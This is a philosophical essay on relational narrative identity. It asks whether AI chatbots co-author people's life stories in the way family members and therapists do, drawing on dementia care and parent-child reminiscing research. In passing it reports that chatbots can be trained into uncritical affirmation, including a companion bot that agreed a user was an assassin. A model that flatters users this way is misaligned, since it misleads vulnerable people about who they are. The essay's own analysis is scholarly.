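# Who helps write a life story: relational narrative identity and whether AI differs from family and therapists

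## How other people help write a life story, and what it would mean for AI to differ

A self-narrative is the story a person tells, aloud or inwardly, about who they are and how they came to be that way. Narrative identity is who a person is, as that story expresses or creates it. Hardly anyone could put together a self-narrative without help. Parents supply stories of the earliest years, siblings dispute accounts of the later ones, and friends or therapists suggest what a divorce or career change meant. Philosophers who hold a relational account of identity go further. They think other people's stories and responses are part of what makes someone who they are, rather than just outside influences.

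People now also talk over their lives with chatbots. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, Osler (2025) imagines telling a chatbot about an uncomfortable conversation at work and reading in reply how brave she was, which gives her a way of judging the day that she might not have found herself. The chatbot is then a co-author, if a co-author is anyone or anything that supplies, selects or interprets material that ends up in a self-narrative. A photograph album also fits that definition, so meeting it shows little. It is harder to settle whether a chatbot differs from a mother, a friend or a therapist in kind or only in degree. The answer depends on what other people contribute to a life story, which philosophers had studied for decades before today's chatbots existed.

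### Being the same person and being someone in particular

A bank clerk checks a customer's passport to find out whether they are the same person who opened the account. Philosophers call this numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing over time. When a woman says after the end of a long marriage that she no longer knows who she is, she means something else, because she does not doubt that she is numerically the same person.

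Marya Schechtman (2018), in *The Constitution of Selves*, first published in 1996, calls the clerk's question the reidentification question and the woman's the characterization question. In her example, an amnesia victim and a confused adolescent can both ask "Who am I?" and mean different things. The amnesiac wants to know which past is hers, while the adolescent knows his past well enough and wants to know which beliefs and values are really his. Schechtman complains that analytic philosophers had treated reidentification as the real metaphysical problem and characterization as a manner of speaking.

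In *The Metaphysics of the Narrative Self*, Rea (2022) uses a comparison with history to argue that the answer to the characterization question should be a story rather than a list of traits. Someone who asks "What happened here?" may want a list of events, which is the same for everybody once the context fixes which events matter. Or they may want a historian's account, which orders the events by cause and importance and so varies with the historian's interests. Rea thinks that someone who wants a full answer to "Who is she?" is asking for the second kind of account. A CV or a family album conveys something about her, but the most thorough answer shows how the facts fit together and which of them matter to her. He offers this only as superficial evidence that narrative partly constitutes who a person is, and his main aim is to show that the idea makes sense.

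Rudder Baker (2016) points out a limit on the whole approach in *Making sense of ourselves*: a person must already exist, in the numerical sense, before there can be a self-narrative. That seems right, but it weakens the narrative view little as long as nobody claims that stories bring human beings into existence. Someone whose family or chatbot has rewritten their life story is still numerically the same person, with the same debts and the same passport.

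### Schechtman's two constraints

Schechtman answers the characterization question with the narrative self-constitution view, which holds that a person makes herself who she is by "organizing one's experience according to an implicit narrative". The phrase is from *The Constitution of Selves*, as quoted in a Metapsychology review of the book. Because the narrative is implicit, nobody has to write it down. It shapes what a person expects and emphasizes. For example, a man who sees himself as the brother who let the family down may hear reproach in an ordinary phone call.

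A life story must satisfy an articulation constraint and a reality constraint. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* describes the articulation constraint as requiring that a person be able to explain why they have adopted their narrative. If someone asks why she never went back to her home town, for example, she must be able to give some answer. The reality constraint requires the narrative to fundamentally cohere with the facts about human beings and their environments. Osler gives two examples of stories that go wrong, one of a person who believes she is Marie Antoinette and one of a cruel person who thinks of himself as self-sacrificing. The reality constraint easily rules out the first story. The second is more difficult because the man may have all his dates and places right but misjudge his own conduct, and the people who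 live with him are best placed to contest that judgement.

Critics have made opposite objections to the reality constraint. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident, overlooks the interpretation needed to establish what is real, and so excludes many people with psychiatric disabilities from full personhood. *Becoming more oneself?*, an article on patients who received deep brain stimulation (electrical stimulation through implanted electrodes) for obsessive-compulsive disorder, contains the opposite complaint, that the view gives too little basis for questioning anyone's self-narrative. Both complaints arise because somebody has to judge whether a story fits the facts, and Schechtman's constraints don't specify who, though in daily life it is usually other people.

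The philosopher Regina Fabry has a different worry about the articulation constraint. It implies that the narrative is already complete in a person's head before anyone asks for it, whereas people often work out what they think happened while telling somebody. Schechtman has since loosened the tie between identity and storytelling. In *Staying Alive* (2014), which she discusses in niin & näin's *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, she compares identity to a piece of music that unfolds over time. Having an identity then need not depend on narrative skill, which matters a good deal for anyone who has lost the ability to tell their own story.

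### Only co-authors

In *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre denied that anyone is the sole author of their life. According to Mela's (2011) reconstruction in *MacIntyre on Personal Identity*, we enter a story that is already under way, in a setting we did not plan, and other people's actions restrict what we can do next. Each of us is the protagonist of one drama and a minor character in many others. In the passage itself, transcribed in *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding* (JAGL, 2020), MacIntyre says that we are at most co-authors of our own stories, and sometimes less.

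MacIntyre thinks that people live stories before they tell them, so others help write a person's story mainly by what they do. If a sister refuses to reconcile with her brother, his story can't become one of reconciliation, whatever anyone says about it afterwards. She also has a story of her own, in which he plays a part. MacIntyre's account includes no helper who comments on people's stories without having a part in any of them. Mela objects that MacIntyre leaves it unclear how much room remains for the individual, since he takes the self to consist ultimately in the social roles it inherits.

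Feminist philosophers reached a similar view by objecting to a modern Western picture that championed the individual. Many of them argued instead that social bonds partly make up the self, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on the Self* recounts. Annette Baier's version starts in childhood. The encyclopedia entry *Baier, Annette (1929–)* quotes her as writing, "Persons essentially are second persons who grow up with other persons". "Second persons" is a pun on the grammatical term, because in her account a child becomes conscious of herself by mastering the word "you", which she does when people address her and she addresses them back.

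According to Versalovic (2023), in *Curating Stories, Caring for Selves*, Françoise Baylis holds that a self-narrative must satisfy an "equilibrium constraint", which requires other people to give it at least minimal uptake. They need not approve of what it describes. If a man describes himself as someone who put his career first, his family can think he was wrong to do so, as long as they recognise that he did. Recognition from a small circle of people can be enough.

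Versalovic applies the test to people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease that weakens the muscles used to move, breathe and speak. She imagines a father who insists he hasn't changed, while his daughter thinks that depending on others has slowed him down and brought him emotionally closer to his family. He may have good reason to include her version in his own, and it may change how he understands the man he was before. Recognition can also fail. One of her interviewees, who had been disabled for 16 years, said that many strangers see the wheelchair, assume its user is mentally incapacitated and refuse to speak to them directly. The strangers are applying a stock story about what a certain kind of person is like, known as a master narrative, and those who know the person well can help resist it. Hilde Lindemann uses the term "holding" for when relatives keep treating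 someone according to the stories that make sense of who that person is.

Catriona Mackenzie's work bears on how much power co-authors have over a person's life story. *Is Mental Privacy a Component of Personal Identity?* reports that she and Mary Walker hold that people create their self-conception rather than discover it, because there is no finished inner self to find. If so, a listener who "helps you find out who you really are" is helping to create that self-conception. Mackenzie and a co-author (2010) also argue that Schechtman's account obscures the distinction between constituting oneself through a narrative and being autonomous. A woman whose parents taught her that she is the helpless one may organise her whole life around that story, which makes it her self-narrative even though she may have had very little say in it. So proof that chatbots help constitute who their users are would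 not settle whether those users govern themselves.

### Causing a story and being part of it

Much of this literature conflates two claims, and the comparison with AI depends on which one we accept. The weaker, causal claim is that other people change our self-narratives. For example, a teacher tells a pupil that she writes well, and the pupil begins to think of herself as a writer. Nobody disputes that this happens. Once the pupil sees herself this way, her story no longer depends on the teacher.

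The stronger, constitutive claim is that what other people tell and recognise is itself part of who someone is. Similarly, a friend's affection for me is part of what our friendship consists in, rather than a separate cause of it, so the friendship ends if her affection does. In *A Theory of the Relational Self*, Wallace (2019) defends a claim this strong, that social relations are constitutive of the self. Rea's view also places part of who someone is in other people's minds. He takes identities to be the contents of narrative representations, and thinks that some of these exist in one person's mind as autobiography while communities hold others collectively as biography.

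Baier's argument shows how easy it is to slide from the weak claim to the strong one. The claim that children need other people to become persons is causal and well supported, but it does not follow that adults still need other people to remain who they are. The facts about childhood therefore do not justify her word "essentially". Baylis's equilibrium constraint is constitutive from the start, because she holds that a story nobody takes up does not settle who the person is. But her view raises an awkward question about whose recognition counts, since a person who needs it only from a small circle could choose flatterers.

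A chatbot that agrees with everything would then easily satisfy the constraint, unless uptake counts only when it comes from someone who could have refused it. Osler thinks that users can train a chatbot to be this kind of agreeable audience. They feel confirmed by another mind when they are really confirming themselves.

Someone who accepts only the causal claim can compare AI with other people by measuring how often chatbots change people's stories, by how much, and in which direction. Accepting the constitutive claim means also asking whether a chatbot is the kind of thing whose response could be part of who a person is.

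### Three ways of telling a story together

Whichever claim is true, co-authors take part to very different extents. Philosophers building on work by the linguist Neal Norrick and by Fabry distinguish three levels of participation, and a family anecdote can pass through all three.

Suppose Nadia tells friends at dinner how she got separated from her family in a railway station when she was eight. A guest who is new to the story asks whether she was frightened or secretly pleased, and Nadia admits to some pride. The guest has only refined the story, without adding a fact, but Nadia may tell it next time as a story about independence. Then her brother Sam, who was there, mentions that she had marched up to the ticket office and demanded an announcement, which she had forgotten. Sam has supplied a substantial detail, which is the middle level. A few dinners later they tell the story together,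 with Sam acting out their father's panic and Nadia playing the ticket clerk, and they create a single thread that neither would produce alone.

Norrick holds that telling a story jointly in this way requires shared telling rights. A speaker has these rights by having been there, as Sam was, or by being reliably informed, as Nadia's husband is after hearing the story twenty times from both of them. The guest has none but can still ask a good question. In research on memory in long-married couples, one husband remarked that if you are not careful, you no longer know who has the right to the story. In the extreme case, which Eleanor Byrne calls narrative deference, a person gives someone else more authority than themselves over an important part of their own story.

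### What a chatbot brings to the telling

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a type of neural network that is in effect a huge collection of numbers. Engineers adjust these numbers by training the network on enormous quantities of text until it is good at predicting which piece of text comes next. Further training, partly on people's ratings of sample answers, makes it reply like a helpful assistant. When a user sends a message, the model processes the conversation so far, the company's standing instructions and any notes that a memory feature has kept from earlier chats. It then generates a reply one short piece at a time, each time picking a likely continuation. If a user asks "Why do I always quarrel with my sister?", the model has no first-hand knowledge of the sister, so its reply draws on patterns in what people have written about sisters and on what this user has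 typed or uploaded.

If Nadia told her story to a chatbot, it could do well what the dinner guest did, but it could not do what Sam did. It might bring up the ticket office again months later, but only because she or someone else had mentioned it. Its telling rights are therefore at best those of an informed party, and in most cases its only informant is the person whose story it is. Osler similarly concedes that a chatbot is not placed in the world in the right way to relate experiences that its user has forgotten. She still expects people to defer to its interpretations, because they treat it partly as another person and partly as an impartial machine.

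### Five alleged differences and three meanings of "kind"

The argument that AI is a new kind of co-author rests on five features. Eight cases, some involving only humans, test these features.

| Alleged difference | The allegation | Cases that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | One system takes part in the self-narratives of millions of people, at any hour | Suggested memories, in therapy and in experiments with chatbots; young adults who ask a chatbot to interpret their lives |
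| Persistence | With persistent memory, a chatbot stores what a user once said and uses it in later conversations | Families who keep the story of a relative with dementia; young adults who ask a chatbot to interpret their lives |
| Commercial incentives | A company profits from the conversation and decides how the co-author behaves | Therapists, whom clients also pay; the changes that companies made to the companion app Replika and to OpenAI's model GPT-4o |
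| Lack of reciprocity | The chatbot is not involved in the relationship as the user is | Parents and children talking about the past; Jaswant Singh Chail, whose AI companion agreed that he was an assassin |
| Uniformity | A few models offer similar words and interpretations to everyone | Personal essays and autobiographies that people write with those models |

Reciprocity between co-authors can take three forms, and a relationship may have some without the others. Each person may help write the other's story, each may be held accountable, and each may have something at stake. Nadia and Sam have all three. A therapist must answer for bad work and could lose her reputation and licence, but her clients don't usually help her make sense of her own life. So lacking one form of reciprocity does not by itself distinguish AI from every human co-author.

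Persistence and commercial incentives are also more closely connected than the table suggests, because how long a record lasts can depend on how the company that keeps it makes money. Osler retells a thought experiment by Robert Clowes about a man with early Alzheimer's disease who relies on an app to remember his favourite places in New York. When the company introduces a subscription, the free version replaces his places with popular tourist sites.

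"Difference in kind" has at least three meanings, so people who agree on every fact about chatbots can still disagree about whether AI differs in kind from human co-authors. First, it may mean that a chatbot cannot be a co-author in the full sense, for example because nothing it produces counts as recognition. The constitutive claim matters most for this meaning, since on the causal claim nearly anything can fill the role. Second, it may mean that different moral duties govern an AI co-author or the company behind it. Such differences are common among human co-authors too. Confidentiality, for example, does not bind a cousin in the way it binds a therapist. A difference in duties therefore would not set AI apart from human co-authors as a group. Third, it may mean that AI has some structural property that no human co-author has to any degree. One candidate is that a company can change, in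 a single update, how a chatbot responds to the millions of people who confide in it. This third claim is the easiest to refute, because a single parent, priest or therapist who had the property even slightly would make the difference one of degree.

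## Families who keep the story of a relative with dementia

The philosopher Hilde Lindemann's sister Carla was born with severe hydrocephaly, a build-up of fluid in the brain, and lived only a short time. On most philosophical accounts, Carla never had the capacities that make someone a person. Lindemann believes that Carla was a person anyway, and that her family gave her an identity through the stories they told about her and the way they treated her. In a review of Lindemann's 2014 book *Holding and Letting Go*, which discusses Carla, Schechtman describes the family's work as largely one-sided because Carla could contribute so little.

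People with dementia come to resemble Carla late in life. A woman who has spent seventy years telling her own story, and disputing other people's versions of it, slowly loses the ability to do either, while her relatives still know the story well. Lindemann thinks the relatives' work matters most at about this point, even though they would no longer count as her co-authors if co-authorship required people to swap stories with each other.

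### Expression, recognition and response

In *Holding One Another (Well, Wrongly, Clumsily) in a Time of Dementia*, Lindemann (2009) defines an identity as a representation of a self, made up of stories about the acts, experiences, relationships and commitments that matter most in a person's life. Some of these stories are from her own point of view and many are from other people's. Other people use them to work out what to expect of her and how to treat her.

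According to Schechtman's summary of the book, keeping someone in an identity takes three steps. The person expresses who she is, other people recognise it, and they respond in a way that fits. Lindemann's article illustrates this with an everyday story whose characters are drawn from real people. Granny, a bossy Southern matriarch with long red fingernails, adores her grown-up son. When he visits, she tells him he looks peaky and brings out a bowl of boiled peanuts. He understands that this is how she looks after him, so he sits on the floor by her chair and eats them while she scratches his head. In doing so, he treats her as the mother who takes care of him, which helps her remain that mother.

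Lindemann compares the process to improvised theatre, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Holding and Letting Go*. The self is like an actor, and the identity is like the character she plays. The other actors keep her in character by picking up her cues, and if they ignore the cues, the character flounders.

Dementia interferes with the first step. In the story, Granny develops what is probably multi-infarct dementia, caused by repeated small strokes, and her family moves her to a nursing home. She takes it for another woman's house and politely waits for the visit to end. She cries and wonders what she did to make everyone too angry to come and see her. Her granddaughter paints her nails red again, and her son plays the guitar for her, which steadies her a little. Lindemann counts both the manicure and the decision to make the journey as holding. Granny doesn't need to remember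 or follow a story for any of this, although her granddaughter has to know one to see why the nails should be red.

### Why relatives in particular

Lindemann's main argument for a special family duty starts with children. Families begin to build a child's identity before birth, when they borrow a crib and talk about the baby as somebody's daughter. A small child can't yet challenge what her parents say about her, so a parent who tells her she will never amount to anything can do lasting harm. Because families have this power and so much depends on it, Lindemann concludes that they have a duty to use it well, and to hold the child in her identity when she struggles to maintain it herself, for instance after she fails an exam.

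This is a good argument about parents, but it doesn't transfer easily to dementia, because Granny's son did not build his mother's identity and never had that kind of power over her. For adults, Lindemann relies more on the claim that strangers cannot provide this care well. That is true of most strangers, but it makes the duty depend on how well someone knows the person, and a friend of fifty years may know Granny better than a son who moved away.

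A better reason comes from Lindemann's passing remark that some identities last only as long as another person stays in the matching role. A woman, for example, cannot be somebody's wife once he has stopped being her husband. A nurse could learn every story about Granny as a mother, but only her children can hold her in that identity, by continuing to be her children.

Françoise Baylis, who proposed the equilibrium constraint, writes about her own mother in *Still Gloria* (2017). Gloria was a nurse from Barbados who founded a medical company in Canada and later developed dementia. Her husband sustained her identity as a wife by visiting regularly, praying with her every night and bringing Valentine's Day cards. Baylis, who lived in another city, reminded her mother by telephone of the successes Gloria had inspired. When Gloria began to insult and hit people, well-meaning friends told Baylis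 that this was the disease and that she had lost her mother some time ago. Baylis found that this made her grief meaningless, because it only made sense if the woman hitting her was still her mother.

Only a few people can hold a relative with dementia in their identity, and this duty may be more than they can bear. In Lindemann's story, an aunt has looked after Granny alone until she is exhausted, and there is no money for help at home. Lindemann therefore thinks societies owe support to families who do this work.

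### Holding well, wrongly and clumsily

Lindemann gives three criteria for stories that hold someone well. The stories must be true in some important respect. A man who never went to medical school and sees no patients isn't a doctor, even if his mother treats him as one. The stories must also be proportionate, since one lie doesn't make a colleague a liar. And they should usually leave the person room to change. Parents may admit that their teenager is a slob, but they should treat him as someone who could reform.

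If a woman who was always well dressed develops Alzheimer's disease, the story about her clothes is still true and still part of who she is. But her sister may have to help her settle for a more relaxed standard, and get used to it herself. Relatives hold her identity wrongly when they insist on the old standard or see her only through a demeaning master narrative. Families can also go wrong by hoping for too much. Lindemann's example is a family who expect a relative in a persistent vegetative state to awaken miraculously, and so imagine her in a future she cannot have. A persistent vegetative state is the only kind of case Lindemann can think of in which an identity should consist only of stories about the past.

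Good holding therefore includes letting stories go when they no longer fit, and sometimes letting the person die. Schechtman recounts a case from the book in which Charlie insists that doctors withhold treatment that his seriously ill friend Edmund had told him he did not want. Lindemann regards this as impeccable holding.

Families face a harder choice when a relative's present wishes contradict her past ones. The book gives the example of a lifelong vegetarian with dementia who insists on having meatballs. Lindemann gives particular weight to what people chose autonomously, which seems to favour the vegetarian's earlier commitment. Schechtman objects that the parts of a life that have little to do with autonomous choice may matter just as much to who someone is, so the present enjoyment of meatballs should count for something too. Lindemann also thinks that a family may sometimes have to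 hold a relative in an identity that she has let go. The reviewer in The Philosophers' Magazine replies that good and bad holding are so hard to tell apart in such cases that families should be humble about their ability to get it right. This advice is sensible, but families still have to decide which wishes to follow.

Baylis's experience also complicates the criterion of truth. Gloria once said that she was going home to her mother, and Baylis answered that her mother was dead. Gloria didn't remember the death, and she shook and cried as if hearing of it for the first time. Baylis had believed that respect for her mother required truthfulness, but she decided afterwards that kindness came first. Lindemann's criterion applies to the stories that make up an identity, so the conflict with it is limited. A daughter who says nothing about the death still treats Gloria as the person she is. She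 would violate the criterion if she invented a more soothing past for her mother and then treated her as the woman who had lived it.

Lindemann's example of clumsy holding comes from the last day of the visit. Granny isn't sure who her visitors are, except that they are family, and she tries three different names for her son. But she tells him to come and have his head scratched before he goes, and afterwards she combs his hair. Lindemann judges this by Joan Tronto's four requirements of attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness to how the other person sees things. Granny attends to her son without knowing quite who he is, but she fails the other three requirements. Lindemann still finds great moral worth in what she does, because it draws on a lifetime of loving him and has more or less the effect she intends.

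Gloria did something similar in 2010. She could barely read and no longer knew how to use a telephone, but she gathered from a newspaper that her daughter had resigned from a public board. She asked her husband to phone Baylis, then offered to find her a lawyer. Although she misunderstood what had happened, she knew that a mother should help. These cases show that a mother can keep holding her children after she can no longer tell them a coherent story.

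### When other people become the main authors

In a 2006 chapter quoted in Thornton's *Narrative identity and dementia* (2020), the philosopher Jennifer Radden and the psychotherapist Joan Fordyce describe how people sustain each other's identities before the illness, mostly without noticing. As one person's memory fails, her relatives must increasingly tell her outright who she is and what she is like, and she can do less and less of the same for them. Radden and Fordyce point out that this burden often falls on women. They also admit that the task can feel false to relatives, who may be angry or disappointed and feel that a stranger has replaced the person they loved. Radden and Fordyce still think that relatives should carry on.

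Thornton complains that they never explain where this obligation comes from, and he thinks the whole idea is dangerously paternalistic. He compares it to the Christmas letters that some British parents send in their babies' names, which turn a few gurgles into a message the baby never meant to send. Those letters are harmless, but carers can do harm when they misread a person with dementia in the same way. In an example Thornton borrows from the psychologist Steven Sabat, a man keeps asking the same question because he can't remember asking it, and his carer decides that he is doing it to annoy her.

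That carer would fail Lindemann's criteria, since her story about the man is false. But the criteria do not fully answer Thornton, because somebody has to apply them. In most families, the person a story is about can object to it, which corrects many mistakes. Once that person can't object, her relatives both write the story and check it. Radden and Fordyce are right that authorship shifts, but without this check, relatives have reason to interpret cautiously and to compare their versions with those of other people who knew her.

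People without dementia also hand over parts of their story, as in Byrne's cases of narrative deference. The experience has to be central to the person's life story, so asking a sister for a forgotten date doesn't count. In Byrne's first example, a father assaulted his young son in front of the boy's mother. The son remembers little and avoids situations that might bring the memories back. As a young adult, he asks his mother what happened and how she thinks it affected his character. He remembers none of the events she describes, but her account makes sense to him, and he begins to use it in his relationships. Byrne's second example is a woman with functional seizures, which resemble epileptic seizures but have a different cause. She often dissociates beforehand without noticing, so she relies on her partner to tell her when a seizure is coming. She also relies on her partner's interpretation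 of her feelings before, during and after the seizure, which affects what she tells her psychiatrist.

This kind of deference helps both of them make sense of experiences that would otherwise be confusing or frightening. In Byrne's view, it depends on how much someone trusts the other person's version compared with her own, so people with little confidence in themselves may defer even to someone they resent or suspect.

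A mother may sincerely blame her son's behaviour on his father's bad influence when her own trauma has shaped that explanation, and the son may then miss a better one. A woman may accept a cruel and false story, such as the claim that she invited a sexual assault, because rejecting it could end the relationship and leave her isolated. An abuser can deliberately wear down a partner's trust in her own memory. A smirk or a silence whenever she tries out her own version can have the same effect over time. Each time she defers, she may trust herself a little less and become more likely to defer again.

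The son in Byrne's examples gives his mother authority over part of his story, but he could take it back if a therapist or his own returning memories gave him reason to. The young adults who now defer to chatbots could do the same, at least in principle. A person in the early stages of dementia can also defer in this way, for instance by asking her husband to answer the doctor's questions. In advanced dementia, authority passes to whoever can still tell the story without her choosing to give it, and she can't take it back if they use it badly.

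### What the body remembers

The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs doubts that identity in dementia depends so heavily on stories. *Embodiment and personal identity in dementia* (Fuchs, 2020) begins with Auguste Deter, the first patient Alois Alzheimer diagnosed with the disease. She complained that she had, so to speak, lost herself. Fuchs replies that there was still someone making the complaint. Deter had lost her knowledge about herself, but she still had the basic sense of being a subject that people have when they wake, before they remember anything about their lives.

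Fuchs argues that body memory helps make someone a particular person. By this he means the skills and habits that a lifetime leaves in the body and that work without any recollection of how they got there. They include riding a bicycle, finding one's way around a familiar house, and responding to another person's tone and gestures, as well as the manners and roles that make up much of a person's character. He describes a 78-year-old patient with advanced dementia who was lethargic, could barely move about independently and mostly failed to recognise his relatives. The man had played football for a club when he was young. One day, when his grandchildren were playing football outside, he got up and joined in, dribbling, doing tricks with the ball and giving expert explanations. For half an hour, Fuchs could see almost no sign of the illness.

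Based on this case, Fuchs accuses narrative and relational theorists, naming Radden and Fordyce, of risking constructing their own picture of the patient when they should look carefully at how he moves and behaves. He also thinks their approach stops working when the patient can no longer converse. A single case from a doctor's own practice can't show how common such episodes are, but it does show that a man whom others might have written off still had something to express that his family had not made up for him.

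A relational philosopher can accept nearly all of this. Baylis herself counts her mother's eye contact, and the way she reached out to stroke someone's hand or face, as contributions to her life story. Lindemann includes familiar objects and rooms among the things that hold people in their identities. Some of Fuchs's examples depend on other people's knowledge, such as the former nurse who mistakes her care home for her workplace, takes charge of the laundry and gives the other patients instructions. Her daughter can see that she is doing a nurse's work, but a new care assistant may think she is just being a nuisance. In Lindemann's terms, the body supplies the expression, and people who know the story are much better at recognising it and responding.

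Fuchs concedes that recognition by others can partly replace the abilities that dementia takes away, and that people with severe dementia have lost part of their identity. But he can explain why such a patient would still be a particular person after her last relative died. This gives him an advantage over the view that other people's stories are all that remains of a person at this stage, which implies that she would not be.

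### What people with advanced dementia still tell

People can also easily underestimate how much someone with dementia can still say. *Family relationships as a source of narrative identity* (Kłosińska and Leszko, 2023) reports on interviews with 15 people in Poland who had moderate to severe dementia. They were aged 66 to 94, 14 were women, and 12 lived in long-term care. Kłosińska met each person once, for about an hour, and began by asking them to say something about themselves. The two researchers then analysed the wording closely to find traces of identity even in broken sentences.

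All 15 participants produced complex stories about themselves. Twelve did so mainly by telling the history of their families, often saying "we" where the interviewer had asked about "you". They tended to organise events by place because they could no longer date them. An 80-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease introduced herself as a potato, a joking regional name that refers to rural origins. She said that she was born "there", that the family moved "here" when her father found a job, and that they were all potatoes. She couldn't say how old she was when they moved. The other three talked more about their health and about depending on their children for money, and they defended their worth against the idea that people without wealth are useless.

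Some participants kept returning to the same part of the story, while others moved forward through it. Kłosińska and Leszko connect this difference with how participants felt about their families, and suggest that repetition may sometimes reflect trauma as well as a failing memory. Interviews of this kind cannot confirm that interpretation, but relatives who hear the same story repeatedly might do well to consider it.

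The study doesn't measure how often family matters this much to people with dementia. The researchers chose these 15 people from a group of 27 because they had built their identities solely around family experiences, and everyone could still communicate. To tell their stories, they also needed an attentive listener who kept asking questions when speech or memory failed. Even so, the interviews support part of Thornton's worry. Relatives who take over the whole story once a doctor has diagnosed advanced dementia may be doing so too soon.

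### Life stories on file

When someone moves into a care home, staff who have never met her have to take over part of the family's work of keeping her story. A written life story is a common way to help them do this. *Before, Behind and Beyond* (Harnett and Möllergren, 2026) reports that Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare wants 98% of residents in dementia care homes to have one. Care homes often provide a template with set questions, such as whether the resident is sociable, short-tempered or a morning person, what she believes and what she likes to eat. Relatives frequently fill it in once she no longer can. The completed life stories tend to omit earlier traumas and sexuality, although both may have been important to who she was.

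A file like this can go out of date. Harnett and Möllergren interviewed six small groups of care staff, nearly all of them nursing assistants, in five Swedish municipalities about what happens when a resident's documented past conflicts with what she seems to want now. A devout Muslim might ask for pork, for example, or a lifelong teetotaller might show an interest in alcohol. The staff were more flexible than the textbooks, which often tell carers to see the person behind the condition, as if any departure from the file must be a symptom. Harnett and Möllergren distinguish three ways the staff talked about a resident: as the person before dementia, with her former habits and interests; as the person behind it; and as the person beyond it, whose identity can continue to change during the illness.

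The researchers listened to staff discuss their practice but did not check what they do at mealtimes. Managers had picked the participants, who may also have wanted to sound professional in front of colleagues. But the staff's reasoning comes close to Lindemann's third criterion, which most life-story templates make hard to meet because questions about what someone was like produce stories about the past.

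Care homes are also starting to use digital life stories, which can combine text with pictures and sound, and AI could help with these. A chatbot could put the template's questions to relatives, turn their answers into a readable account and retell parts of it to the resident. It would be collecting, storing and repeating stories, which is part of holding. It could also answer a resident's question forty times without suspecting her of asking out of spite. If someone told it that a resident kept rearranging the laundry, it could find in her file that she used to be a nurse and suggest that staff give her towels to fold.

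The chatbot would depend on other people for nearly everything else. If her son left out a first marriage, the chatbot would leave it out too, unless another informant mentioned it. It would keep describing her as a teetotaller until somebody noticed that she now likes wine. A paper file has both weaknesses too, so they are poor evidence that AI differs in kind. The chatbot also couldn't hold Gloria in her identity as a mother the way Baylis could, by being her daughter. But a nursing assistant can't do that either, and nobody concludes that nursing assistants have no part in holding the people they look after.

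Family members can continue to co-author a relative's life story when mutual storytelling has largely gone, as Baylis did after her mother, Gloria, stopped speaking. A chatbot's inability to swap life stories is therefore not enough on its own to exclude it as a co-author. Baylis's later, one-sided work does draw on decades of mutual storytelling with Gloria, and the same is true of Granny and her son. Carla and her family never had such a history, but she was a child whom they loved and could lose.

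## Parents and children talking about the past

Unlike a person with dementia, a toddler may remember feeding the ducks last week but not yet know how to turn the memory into a story, or which parts other people will want to hear. She learns this largely by talking about the past with adults, most often her parents, who for some years know much more of her story than she does.

Habermas and Reese (2015) point out in *Getting a life takes time* that children can more or less tell a story about one event by the early school years, with adults' help, but that a life story emerges only in adolescence. A life story links separate events to one another and to the person telling them. Dorian, a 20-year-old in their research, makes such links when he explains why he wants to become a carpenter. He lived in the Amazon region with his parents for four years as an early adolescent, felt indebted to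 the people there for their hospitality, and thought that a carpenter's skills would make him useful if he went back.

### One incident, two conversations

Elaborative reminiscing is a style of conversation that helps small children tell stories about their own past. The parent asks open questions, adds details, confirms what the child says and talks about how people felt.

Imagine that Maya is two and a half, and that a dog ate her sandwich at the beach last weekend. In a sparse conversation about it, her mother asks whether they went to the beach, and Maya says yes. Her mother asks what the dog did. Maya says nothing, so her mother repeats the question, then gives up and says, "It ate your sandwich, didn't it?" Maya nods, but her mother has recalled the event for her.

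In the elaborative version, Maya starts the conversation herself by pointing at a dog in the street. "We met a dog at the beach, too," says her mother. "What did he do?" Maya doesn't answer, so her mother adds some detail and asks again: "He was big and wet, and he came right up to our blanket. What did he take?" "Sammich!" says Maya. Her mother says yes, he took her sandwich, and asks how she felt. Maya says she was cross. Her mother agrees, and adds that Maya stopped crying when Daddy gave her half of his sandwich.

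Maya has still said very little. But the open questions left her something to recall, the wet dog gave her a cue, and she knows from her mother's "yes" that she was right. She has also heard a complete story, including a feeling and why it passed. *Teaching Elaborative Reminiscing to Support Autobiographical Memory and Relationships*, an article about using the same style in aged care, explains that these techniques let children contribute more than they could alone. With practice, children learn to use the techniques themselves.

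Talking about feelings may affect children's mental health as well as their storytelling. Koh and Wang (2021), in *Mother–Child Reminiscing About Emotionally Negative Events and Children’s Long-Term Mental Health*, asked European-American and Chinese-American mothers to discuss an upsetting event with their four-and-a-half-year-olds. In both groups, children whose mothers used more words for negative emotions had fewer emotional and behavioural problems at age seven. The study was observational, however, so the link may exist because such conversations are easier with a calm child.

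### The Growing Memories trial

To test whether the style itself makes a difference, researchers have to change how some mothers talk and leave others alone. The psychologist Elaine Reese and Rhiannon Newcombe, then a doctoral student, did this with 115 mothers in Dunedin, New Zealand, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Conversation counts for kids*.

ANZCTR's *Growing Memories* (2019), the trial's entry in a public clinical trials registry, describes the method. The study began in 1999, when the children were 19 months old. The researchers drew numbers from a container to decide which mothers would be coached in reminiscing. Two research assistants coached those mothers at home when the children were 21, 25 and 29 months old, for about 15 minutes each time. The same assistants visited the other mothers equally often, tested the children's language and memory, and chatted about child development,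 but gave no training in reminiscing. The coached families are therefore unlikely to have done better merely because a friendly expert visited them.

*How to talk to your toddler to safeguard their well-being* (Reese, 2022) illustrates its advice with a toddler who says "baa baa" as the car passes a farm, because she visited one the week before. The parent takes up the topic, asks what she saw there, praises the answer and stops when she loses interest.

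When the children were 32 and 44 months old, the researchers recorded each mother and child discussing three recent events with no researcher in the room. At 44 months, a researcher also interviewed the children using prompts such as "Anything else?", which gave them no details to repeat. The scorers did not know which mothers had been coached. Leyva (2008), in an article on reminiscing in low-income families, counts the trial among the experiments confirming that elaborative reminiscing improves children's memory of their own past and their ability to narrate it.

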